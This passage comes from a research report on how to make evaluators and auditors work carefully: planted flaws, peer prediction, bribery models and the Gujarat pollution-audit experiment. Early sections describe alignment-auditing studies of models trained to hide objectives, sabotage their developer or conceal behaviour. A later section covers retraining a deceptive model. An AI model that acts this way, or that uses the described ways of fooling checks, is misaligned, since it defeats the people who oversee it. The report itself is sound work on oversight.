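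*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. This shows that people can find a concealed flaw, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 99%. The teams also knew that they were playing a game, so the exercise measured their skill more than the care they would take on a routine job.

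*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that the exercise is hard to repeat, because people can't play the same game again once they know the answer and skilled investigators are hard to recruit. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent to investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

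The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if at least one was correct. A safety tester who reported ten possible flaws, nine of them imaginary, would be much less useful. To measure false alarms, the principal has to include some models without a planted flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was an easier test than the 2025 game.

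### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues argue that the flaw in the 2025 game was realistic because real chatbots also exploit weaknesses in reward models, which is partly why they tell users what they want to hear. But a realistic flaw can still be unrealistically easy or hard to find. When the researchers planted the same flaw in Meta's Llama 3.3, two questioning techniques that had sometimes exposed it in the original model almost never worked.

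The results from *AuditBench* show how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. Some models learned the behaviour from documents that describe it, and others from conversations that demonstrate it. They also received one of two kinds of training in concealment, one weaker than the other. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a principal could make a tester look more than twice as good by choosing the easier models.

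Planting a flaw can also leave traces that a natural flaw might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models that had been trained to have a narrow trait. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after this training can reveal its subject, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A tester with access to both versions could find the flaw by looking for signs of planting, much as workers can find gold questions by counting. Real flaws may arise from many parts of a model's training, so this shortcut might miss them.

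The training may also damage the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car. A computer could easily distinguish their step-by-step reasoning from the original model's, and they had become worse at ordinary conversation. Retraining them with a different method reversed much of this damage. One technique for reading a model's internal activity then revealed the hidden rule more often in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

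Damaged models are not always harder to investigate. Wang, Bau and Wallace also built medical models with planted biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models biased by race, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, but among those biased by gender, the ones that were better at conversation revealed less. A principal therefore can't correct for damage by adjusting a tester's score up or down, but it can reduce the damage by undoing part of the training. In one medical model, undoing a fifth of the change made by training brought the model closer to the original and left the planted bias as strong as before.

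How the principal should pay testers also depends on how hard the planted flaw is to find. If a careful tester finds it only 22% of the time and a careless one never does, penalising every miss catches all careless testers but also penalises 78% of careful ones. When care takes $20 of effort and the penalty is losing a $100 stake, the penalty is barely enough to make care worthwhile. A bonus of slightly more than $90 for finding the flaw gives testers about the same incentive and costs the principal only about $20 per careful tester on average, provided that testers can't earn it by guessing.

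## Comparing evaluators with one another

Golden questions and planted flaws require the principal to know some of the right answers. If finding those answers costs too much, the principal can compare evaluators' reports with one another instead. Two evaluators who can't communicate have little to agree on except the truth, so matching reports suggest that both did the work.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an early application, a computer game. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish showed the same picture to two players and rewarded them if they typed the same description. To make collusion harder, von Ahn and Dabbish banned some words and paired players at random for each picture. The game labelled pictures cheaply, and nobody had to check the labels.

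### Paying for agreement

Suppose the principal sends each job to two evaluators, who must answer A or B. The two answers are equally likely to be right. Careful work takes effort that an evaluator values at $20 and finds the right answer 90% of the time, and the evaluators make their mistakes independently. The principal never learns the right answer. It pays each evaluator $100 if they agree and nothing if they don't.

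Two careful evaluators are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of jobs. Each earns an average of $82, or $62 after subtracting the cost of effort. If one of them guesses instead, they agree half the time and the guesser earns an average of $50. An evaluator who expects the other to be careful therefore does better by being careful too. Reporting honestly is also better than lying, because whichever answer an evaluator finds, there is an 82% chance that the other has found the same one. Careful, honest work is therefore an equilibrium, even though the principal doesn't know any of the answers.

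Unfortunately, it isn't the only one.

| What both evaluators do | How often they agree | Average pay | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully and report honestly | 82% | $82 | $62 |
| Guess independently | 50% | $50 | $50 |
| Always answer A | 100% | $100 | $100 |

If one evaluator always answers A, the other gains nothing by working carefully, because careful answers would match only half the time and earn $30 after subtracting the cost of effort. Always answering A is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays both evaluators more than honesty does. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), early schemes of this kind generally had this fault.

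Paying for agreement also discourages unusual answers. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Or suppose 95% of images are acceptable and careful screeners are right 90% of the time. A screener who sees a problem has only a 36% chance that a careful partner saw one too, and so is more likely to match the partner by reporting that the image is fine.

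*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction. The original version scored each report by how well it predicted another evaluator's, and it required the principal to know how evaluators' reports were related. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed this requirement for questions with two answers by using several jobs at once. The score is

agreement on the same job − agreement on different jobs.

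Two careful evaluators agree on 82% of shared jobs. If the principal compares one evaluator's answer on one job with the other's answer on a different job, they agree 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 32 points. Evaluators who always answer A agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero. Those who guess also score zero. Subtracting the second rate also keeps evaluators from being penalised for honest but unusual answers. When a screener sees a problem in an image, their partner reports one 36% of the time, compared with 14% for images overall. Reporting the problem therefore scores 36 − 14, or 22 points on average, while reporting that the image is fine would score 64 − 86, or minus 22.

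### Agreeing on the wrong thing

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that such corrections work only if evaluators have nothing else to agree on. Its main example is students marking one another's essays. The students could base their marks on an essay's length and number of grammatical mistakes, which they can see at a glance without reading it.

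In the running example, suppose both evaluators pick whichever chatbot answer is longer, and length is unrelated to quality. Their choices match on every shared job and half the time when compared across different jobs, so they score 50 points. If the principal pays a flat fee plus $1 a point, they earn a bonus of $50 for no effort. Careful evaluators earn a bonus of $32 and keep $12 of it after the cost of their effort.

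Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out in every case if payment depends only on evaluators' reports and the principal doesn't know in advance how their findings are related. Their proof considers a cue that evaluators can observe without effort and that has the same statistical pattern as careful findings. The principal can't tell the two kinds of report apart, so it must pay the same for both, and every evaluator prefers to report the cue because it is easier.

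Gao and colleagues let the principal spot-check each job with probability p by asking a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, to do it as well. The trusted evaluator can make mistakes but has no bias. For unchecked jobs, the principal can either pay a flat amount or use peer prediction. They ask how large p must be in each case.

Suppose the trusted evaluator is also right 90% of the time, and a checked evaluator earns $1 a point for agreeing with the trusted one, with the same correction. Careful work then earns $32 on a checked job, and picking the longer answer earns nothing.

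- With flat pay for unchecked jobs, care is worthwhile if 32p ≥ 20, so p must be at least 62.5%.
- With peer prediction for unchecked jobs, careful evaluators keep $12 a job after effort, whether or not the principal checks it. Evaluators who all pick the longer answer get 50(1 − p). Honesty pays at least as well only if p is 76% or more.

Halving the peer bonus lowers the second figure to 71%, and it falls to 62.5% only when there is no bonus. With flat pay, checks only have to make up for one evaluator's effort. With a peer bonus, they also have to outweigh the reward evaluators get for following the cue together.

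Flat pay also gives a stronger guarantee. At 62.5%, careful work is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is an evaluator's best choice whatever the others do. At 76%, careful work is only the equilibrium that evaluators prefer, and they could still end up in the other one.

The theorem's main condition is that, if effort were free and the principal checked nothing, the no-effort equilibrium would exist and pay every evaluator at least as much as honesty would. Gao and colleagues show that peer-prediction schemes from a dozen papers meet this condition, assuming that all evaluators see exactly the same cue and that it points to each possible answer equally often.

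The assumption of a perfectly shared cue matters greatly. If evaluators judged length by eye and agreed on only 75% of jobs, they would score 25 points instead of 50. The rate needed with peer prediction would then fall to 52%, and the peer bonus would reduce the number of checks. Gao and colleagues reply that evaluators who see the same description can always derive a perfectly shared cue from it, for example by answering A whenever the text starts with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. But two strangers would have to settle on the same rule, which is much less likely than both noticing which answer is longer.

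Experiments on people don't settle how often participants collude on uninformative answers. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can verify, found the evidence for them sparse and weak, and advised against using them for now. Most of the schemes are so complicated that participants can't see how honesty affects their pay.

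In one of the more encouraging trials in Lehmann's review, which had 1,284 participants, people forecast more accurately when they expected to earn more by matching a panel of proven forecasters than when their pay didn't depend on accuracy. But the panel was a trusted reference group, so the trial was closer to a spot check than a comparison among equals.

### How many checks a peer comparison is worth

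*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It measures a peer scheme by the share of jobs a principal would have to check against the right answers to get the same effort for the same total pay. A scheme with a *spot check equivalence* of 50% motivates people as much as checking half of their work would.

One simulation had 50 workers who each did 50 jobs, with five workers on every job and four possible answers. Workers competed in a tournament and earned a fixed amount for each person they outscored. When everyone worked at 60% of full effort, counting agreements between workers did better than checking 60% of the jobs. More elaborate scores did slightly worse than checking half. All the schemes did badly when everyone made little effort, because careless colleagues are a poor standard of comparison.

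Xu and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from those of Gao and colleagues. The two that concern pay are that Gao and colleagues add up pay job by job instead of holding a tournament, and that they keep the size of the rewards fixed. Larger rewards do reduce the checking needed. In the running example, paying $10 a point on checked jobs lowers the required checking rate from 62.5% to 6.25%. But adding the original peer bonus would still raise that rate to about 11%, so larger rewards alone don't make peer prediction useful.

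The remaining difference is that careless workers in the simulation answer at random and independently, so they have no cue to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues accept that Gao and colleagues' criticism may still be very strong where workers can observe a cue with little effort. Preference labellers have such a cue, because they can tell much more easily whether a chatbot sounds authoritative than whether it is right. The simulated values therefore show how well peer comparison deters random clicking, and a buyer of preference labels should expect it to work less well.

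### Choosing checks by what evaluators report

A principal can also make do with fewer checks by checking some reports more often than others. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies students who mark an essay as good or poor and earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks the mark and agrees. In one example, 80% of essays are good, students and assistants are each right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading.

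With a fixed checking rate, the assistant has to check half of the essays. Under the best scheme that varies the rate with the student's report, a student who reports "good" has a 10% chance of being checked, and one who reports "poor" has a 29% chance. With three students per essay, the assistant checks only 18% of the essays.

This works because the easiest way to cheat is to call every essay good, which matches the assistant's mark 74% of the time. The scheme checks "good" marks less often, so it rewards them less often. At these rates, a student who always reports "good" earns no more than one who always reports "poor", and both do only as well as an honest student once the effort of grading is subtracted. The scheme sometimes ignores an assistant's mark that is already available, because using it to reward more "good" marks would make always reporting "good" attractive again.

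Zarkoob and colleagues prove that checking more often where students disagree can't reduce the assistant's work if honesty has to be a dominant strategy. The scheme must then work even if all the other students are careless, in which case their marks are uninformative. A principal that is confident most evaluators are careful could accept a weaker guarantee and use disagreements to decide what to check.

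### Peers against known answers

Bohren and Kravitz rank the two methods in the opposite order from Gao and colleagues. In their model of the image-screening website, comparing workers with one another generally works better than inserting images with known answers, partly because each comparison tests two workers at once. Suppose the site has 100 images and pays for 50 extra labels. If it sends 50 of the images to a second worker, 100 of the 150 labels can be compared with another label, so each label has a two-thirds chance of being tested. If it uses the extra labels on images with known answers, that chance is only one-third.

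The two analyses differ in their assumptions.

| | Bohren and Kravitz | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What careful work reveals | The truth, every time | The truth, with some errors |
| What careless evaluators can see | Nothing | A free cue that looks the same to everyone |
| What evaluators expect of one another | Care | Possibly that all will follow the cue |
| What the principal wants to keep low | Its wage bill | The number of trusted checks |

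The second and third rows explain most of the disagreement. Under the single-image contract that pays only after a check, a confirmed rejection is worth an average of 40 cents an image and a confirmed approval about 2 cents. If all workers rejected everything, they would each earn 40 cents an image without looking. The site would soon notice, since it expects to reject only 5% of images. But if they all rejected only the 5% with, say, the longest file names, the rejection rate would look normal. They would earn 4 cents an image, as careful workers do, and save the 2 cents of effort.

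Peer comparison is therefore reasonable for simple tasks done by strangers who have no obvious shortcut in common. Preference labels usually offer such a shortcut, so a buyer should spend at least some of its budget on trusted checks.

### Evaluators who consult the same AI model

An AI model can provide a far better cue than length. Two labellers who paste the same question into the same chatbot will usually get the same answer, and their answers may match almost as often if they use different chatbots.

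*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. This figure is averaged over all pairs of 71 models, using their answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

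Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Similar training may not explain all of this overlap. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who answered wrongly would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Accurate models may also be marked wrong together on questions where the official answer is wrong.

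Shared errors make a majority vote less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions some model gave the right answer but the vote did not select it.

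The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to preference labels, because two people who are both wrong about a choice between A and B always agree. The relevant measure for these labels is how often both people are wrong on the same job. Two independent labellers who are each right 90% of the time are both wrong on 1% of jobs. If both copy their answers from the same model, and it is right 90% of the time, they are both wrong on 10% of jobs, and the principal sees perfect agreement.

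Trusted checks are also weaker against this kind of cue. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. Someone who copies it scores 24 points when checked against the trusted evaluator, compared with 32 for careful work. At $1 a point, careful work earns only $8 more than copying, which doesn't cover the $20 of effort it takes, even if the principal checks every job.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose rewarding only the agreement that an AI model can't explain. The principal asks a model to label the jobs and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the principal compares labellers' agreement on the same job with their agreement on different jobs. Labellers who copied the model gave the same answer throughout a group, so they score zero. Careful labellers still tend to agree about which jobs the model got wrong,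 so they score about 20 points if the model is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of theirs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels after replacing some of the labellers with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. On a set of preference labels, the method ranked a real labeller above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternatives. It worked reliably only when the principal used the same model as the cheats. It also isn't designed to catch labellers who form their own view and then blend it with the model's.

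Better models will make the method less effective. If the model in the example were right 90% of the time, careful labellers would score less than 12 points, because the model would make fewer mistakes for them to agree on.

Peer prediction can also be used to test AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. They used this score to retrain an eight-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. The retraining restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, although the expert was about 60 times smaller. When they instead asked a small model to judge answers directly, it did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

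Their theorems assume that each model has a single private answer to each question, and show that honesty is then an exact or approximate equilibrium. They don't cover models that collude or that all follow a second, shared cue. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models trained on similar data may share many such cues even without colluding.

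## Changing who selects and pays the evaluator

Random audits, planted cases and peer comparison all rely on the principal controlling most of what the evaluator stands to gain or lose, which is often not the case. When a factory hires the firm that measures its pollution, or a developer hires the firm that tests its model, the evaluator's next contract depends on the party it is judging.

In the running example, careful work costs the evaluator $20, the stake is $100 and an audit rate of 20% is enough. Now suppose that careful work would turn up a fault, and that the client will hire the evaluator again only if the report is clean. If the repeat business is worth V to the evaluator, and a failed audit doesn't put it at risk, honest work pays only if

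qS ≥ e + V, which means q ≥ (e + V)/S.

If V is $50, the principal has to audit 70% of jobs. If V is $150, no audit rate is high enough, because even an evaluator certain of being audited would rather lose the $100. If someone other than the client assigns the work, V is zero and the required rate drops back to 20%.

Evidence from credit ratings gives some support to this view. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

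### Bribes and honest outsiders

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) provides the standard model of a corruptible evaluator. A principal employs a supervisor to investigate an agent whose productivity the principal can't see. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of it and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof, but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. If hiding it benefits the agent, the agent will share the benefit with the supervisor. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to produce the proof as the agent would pay to have it hidden.

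In outsourced evaluation, the supervisor is the evaluator and the agent is the factory or developer being evaluated. A renewed contract can serve as the bribe instead of cash.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) adds a second examiner to a model in which shareholders depend on auditors for information about a manager. The internal auditor, who corresponds to the outsourced evaluator, costs nothing but may take bribes. The external auditor is costly but always honest. Raising the manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Shareholders therefore shouldn't maximise deterrence, even if punishments have no upper limit, everyone is indifferent to risk and auditing is free. Becker's advice to raise penalties fails here because the person punished can pay the evaluator to keep quiet. The punishment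 can't be trivial either, since auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose and the auditors have good information.

Kofman and Lawarree also show that the best contract may include random external audits. A made-up example shows why. A regulator delays a model's release if an evaluator reports a fault. The delay costs the developer $100,000 and brings the regulator no money, so the developer would pay the evaluator up to $100,000 for a clean report.

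The regulator could outbid the developer with a reward of just over $100,000 for each fault reported. Or it could send an honest outsider to re-examine a random share, q, of the jobs with clean reports. If the outsider finds a hidden fault, the developer suffers the delay anyway, and the evaluator loses future work worth S, which is $200,000 here. For a delay costing F, the developer will now pay at most (1 − q)F, and the evaluator will accept no less than qS. No bribe suits them both once q exceeds

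F/(F + S).

The table assumes that one job in five has a fault and that an external audit costs $30,000.

| Cost of a delay to the developer | Reward needed per reported fault | Cost of rewards per job | External audit rate needed | Cost of external audits per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 33% | $8,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | 50% | $12,000 |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 | 67% | $16,000 |

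Random external audits cost less than rewards in every row, and less than re-examining every clean report, which would cost $24,000 a job. But the regulator has to check evaluators more often if it punishes developers more harshly. It can check them less often if the evaluator's stake is higher. If S were $400,000, the audit rate in the first row would fall from 33% to 20%.

Some evaluators would refuse a bribe even without a reward for doing so. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal that can't tell which auditors are honest. To deter collusion, it has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, and sometimes it does better to tolerate some collusion. Suppose nine evaluators in ten are honest. In the first row, rewards cost $20,000 a job, and without them the dishonest tenth would hide a fault on 2% of jobs. The rewards are worth paying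 only if a hidden fault does more than $1 million of harm. With random external audits, which cost $8,000 a job, this threshold falls to $400,000. Both thresholds would be lower if developers took less care because they hoped to get a dishonest evaluator.

A client can also pay an evaluator not to investigate at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this kind of deal to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it if investigating is cheap and likely to produce information. When investigating is expensive, as weeks of safety testing are, the evaluator saves money by not doing it, so a client may be able to buy a blank report for very little.

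### The Gujarat experiment

Plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, seem to have been buying reports of this sort. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions. The firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons and sends its readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Gujarat calls these firms environmental auditors, but in this report's terms they are the evaluators, the plants are their clients and the board is the principal.

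Under the rules, the board could withdraw an evaluator's licence for inaccurate reports, and a firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for a report on average, and some people in the business said some cost just 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Doing the work properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area. Many firms therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board didn't trust the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

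Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of 473 eligible plants for a new scheme in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an evaluator at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the evaluator a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant paid nothing.
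- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, an evaluator's pay depended on how well its readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees a plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

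Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old scheme, so the researchers could compare evaluators' readings with independent ones in both groups. In the old scheme, evaluators reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. The evaluators' readings also clustered just below the limit.

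| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits at plants in the old scheme, while the evaluators reported 85%. About 29% of the evaluators' readings were therefore falsely reported as compliant. The new scheme cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better firms joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement, because firms that worked in both schemes reported more violations in the new one.

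Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last evaluator's visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old scheme. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old scheme. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

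The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. An honest report changes what a client does only if the principal acts on it, and the board was much more likely to act on very high readings. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

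Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In a parallel trial, doubling the board's own inspections had no clear effect on pollution, according to preliminary results in Duflo and colleagues' report for 3ie, a research funder.

### What the backchecks contributed

The experiment doesn't show what 20% random audits would have achieved by themselves. The sample was too small to test the new scheme's four parts separately, so every plant in the scheme got all four.

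Evaluators in the new scheme reported higher pollution from the start, before anyone had announced a penalty for failing a backcheck. Random assignment, the higher fee and fear of some later penalty could each explain this. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the new scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend. This suggests that the pay mattered, but every evaluator in the new scheme got it at the same time, so some other change at that time may have contributed to the jump.

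The pay was also too small to explain on its own why evaluators took proper readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking them cost an evaluator about 26,000 rupees more per plant than taking none, while the gap between the highest and lowest fees was 17,500 rupees. An evaluator that cared only about that year's profit would have skipped the readings and accepted the lowest fee. Those that took the readings must have had another motive, such as keeping their licence or their place in the scheme, or a preference for honesty once no plant was paying them to lie.

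The closest thing to a test of backchecks alone comes from the old scheme, where plants chose and paid their evaluators. Firms that had recently had a plant backchecked under this scheme reported more accurately afterwards, perhaps because they realised they could be backchecked again. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They also did not choose old-scheme plants for backchecks purely at random, but favoured those whose evaluators worked in both schemes.

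Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work only in combination. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and backchecks would be a weak deterrent. If nobody checked, a firm could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. The argument is plausible and fits the formula with V, but the experiment didn't test it. A trial could test it by giving some plants random assignment without backchecks and others backchecks without random assignment.

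Governments have since adopted random assignment more readily than central payment. According to 3ie, Gujarat's board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme citing the study in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment. The national Environment Audit Rules, issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), also require it, although an auditor's listed duties include work assigned by the plant itself. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they don't mention the conflict of interest that arises when a plant pays its auditor. If plants end up paying, a randomly assigned auditor may still want to keep them happy, for instance to be paid promptly.

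### Paying for vigilance

A principal that takes over paying the evaluator also has to decide what to pay for. One option is a bounty for each fault found, which costs nothing when the evaluator finds none. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that bounties would fail in AI safety.

They model a proposal by Clark and Hadfield (2019) for *regulatory markets*, in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators (the evaluators) to show that they meet the targets. An evaluator first decides whether to invest in good tests, which cost it one unit of profit. Companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Good tests catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, and poor tests never do.

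Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay evaluators. Under a *bounty incentive*, the government pays an evaluator for catching unsafe companies. Under a *vigilant incentive*, it pays every evaluator but takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. The table shows the evaluator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

| What companies do | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, poor tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, poor tests |
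|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the tests are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because of the companies in the last row, which act safely only when they face good tests. An evaluator that pays for good tests therefore catches none of these companies and collects no bounty, however large. Evaluators then stop investing in tests, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, an evaluator with good tests keeps its payment when companies behave well, while one with poor tests loses it.

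The first row shows a weakness of the vigilant incentive. If companies are safe regardless, evaluators earn more by using poor tests. In simulations where evaluators and companies copied whoever was doing well, some evaluators became complacent and unsafe companies returned.

Bounties looked better in the inspection game, where a bonus for each piece of careless work that audit staff caught lowered the careless rate. But evaluators in that game couldn't tell whether an audit was coming, whereas companies in Bova and colleagues' model see how good the tests are before they act. A developer that works with a tester for weeks could probably judge the tester's skill, so the model's result seems the better guide to safety testing. Bounties also tempt evaluators to exaggerate or invent faults. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could have the same effects as a bounty if it gave the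 highest ratings to evaluators who caught the most companies.

Their main result assumes that the government always learns what an evaluator missed. If it discovers only one miss in five, the payment has to be at least five times the cost of good tests, for the same reason that an evaluator with only the fee to lose must be paid at least e/q. Vigilant incentives therefore still depend on audits, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies independently.

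They also find that very generous payments lead evaluators to keep good tests even when companies would take the risk anyway, which slows down some companies whose risks are worth taking. Few firms may want to enter a business in which they could lose their income by missing one danger.

Later work models whether the government would monitor anyone at all. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) studies a game between users, AI developers and regulators, and concludes that regulators' own incentives matter and that discerning users are vital. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play a version of this game in which regulators benefit when people trust and use AI. If users ignored the regulators' record, regulators would get this benefit without enforcing anything. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) finds that regulators are more likely to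 oversee AI companies if failing to do so would damage the regulators' reputation, and that they stop once oversight becomes too expensive. These results come from models, so they don't show how much reputation matters to real regulators.

### Access and expertise

Clients know things about evaluators that a central office may not. A developer, for example, may know which testers understand its model. Random assignment in Gujarat sacrificed little expertise, because any certified team could take a chimney reading with standard equipment. Testing a new AI model is much less standardised.

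Suppose half the available testers are specialists who find a dangerous flaw 60% of the time, and the others find it 20% of the time. If a regulator picks a tester at random and the tester reports honestly, the regulator will learn of the flaw 40% of the time. A developer that always hired a specialist would expose the flaw more often, as long as the specialist withheld fewer than one finding in three. But a developer that wanted reassurance could hire one of the weaker testers instead. The regulator does best by drawing at random from the specialists alone, provided it can identify them. Trying testers out on models with planted flaws could help it do so.

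Frequent reassignment also wastes what evaluators learn about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year when an evaluator has to learn a lot about the client first, as an accountant does with a company's books. If learning how a developer works takes four weeks and each yearly test takes two, a new tester every year spends six weeks per test, while one who stays for three years averages just over three. But longer relationships may make evaluators lenient. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited before. A fixed term that the client can't renew or cut short limits this problem, because pleasing the client brings no further work.

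Reputation may also discipline evaluators whom clients choose. Duflo and colleagues expect it to work best in markets with few evaluators, though they found some evidence that accurate firms could charge more even in Gujarat. But they point to recent American experience as a sign that a concentrated market isn't enough without oversight.

A regulator can assign an evaluator more easily than it can secure the access the evaluator needs. In India, government-assigned auditors have a legal right to enter a plant, take samples and see relevant documents. AI testers now rely largely on access that developers grant voluntarily. A similar legal right would stop a developer from shutting them out, but it would not make the developer's engineers helpful or quick to answer questions. Even in Gujarat, plants knew the date of each evaluator's visit in advance and could run their pollution controls harder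 that day.

One compromise, based on the two examiners in Kofman and Lawarree's model, is that the developer could keep a tester who knows its systems while the regulator sends an independent team to re-examine a random share of that tester's work. The independent team would need less expertise if the tester had to hand over its records and test code, since repeating a test is usually easier than inventing one. It might still miss a danger the tester never looked for. It would also have to stay honest. Kofman and Lawarree assume that their external auditor does, but Duflo and colleagues warn that over more than two years, the colleges doing the backchecks might have started colluding with the evaluators.

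## How people respond to random checks

The models in earlier sections assume that evaluators weigh the effort they save against the chance that an audit catches them, and that principals audit only when it is worth the cost. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions on call-centre staff, laboratory volunteers and factories, and a scandal at an accounting firm is another test.

### Call-centre staff and false pledges

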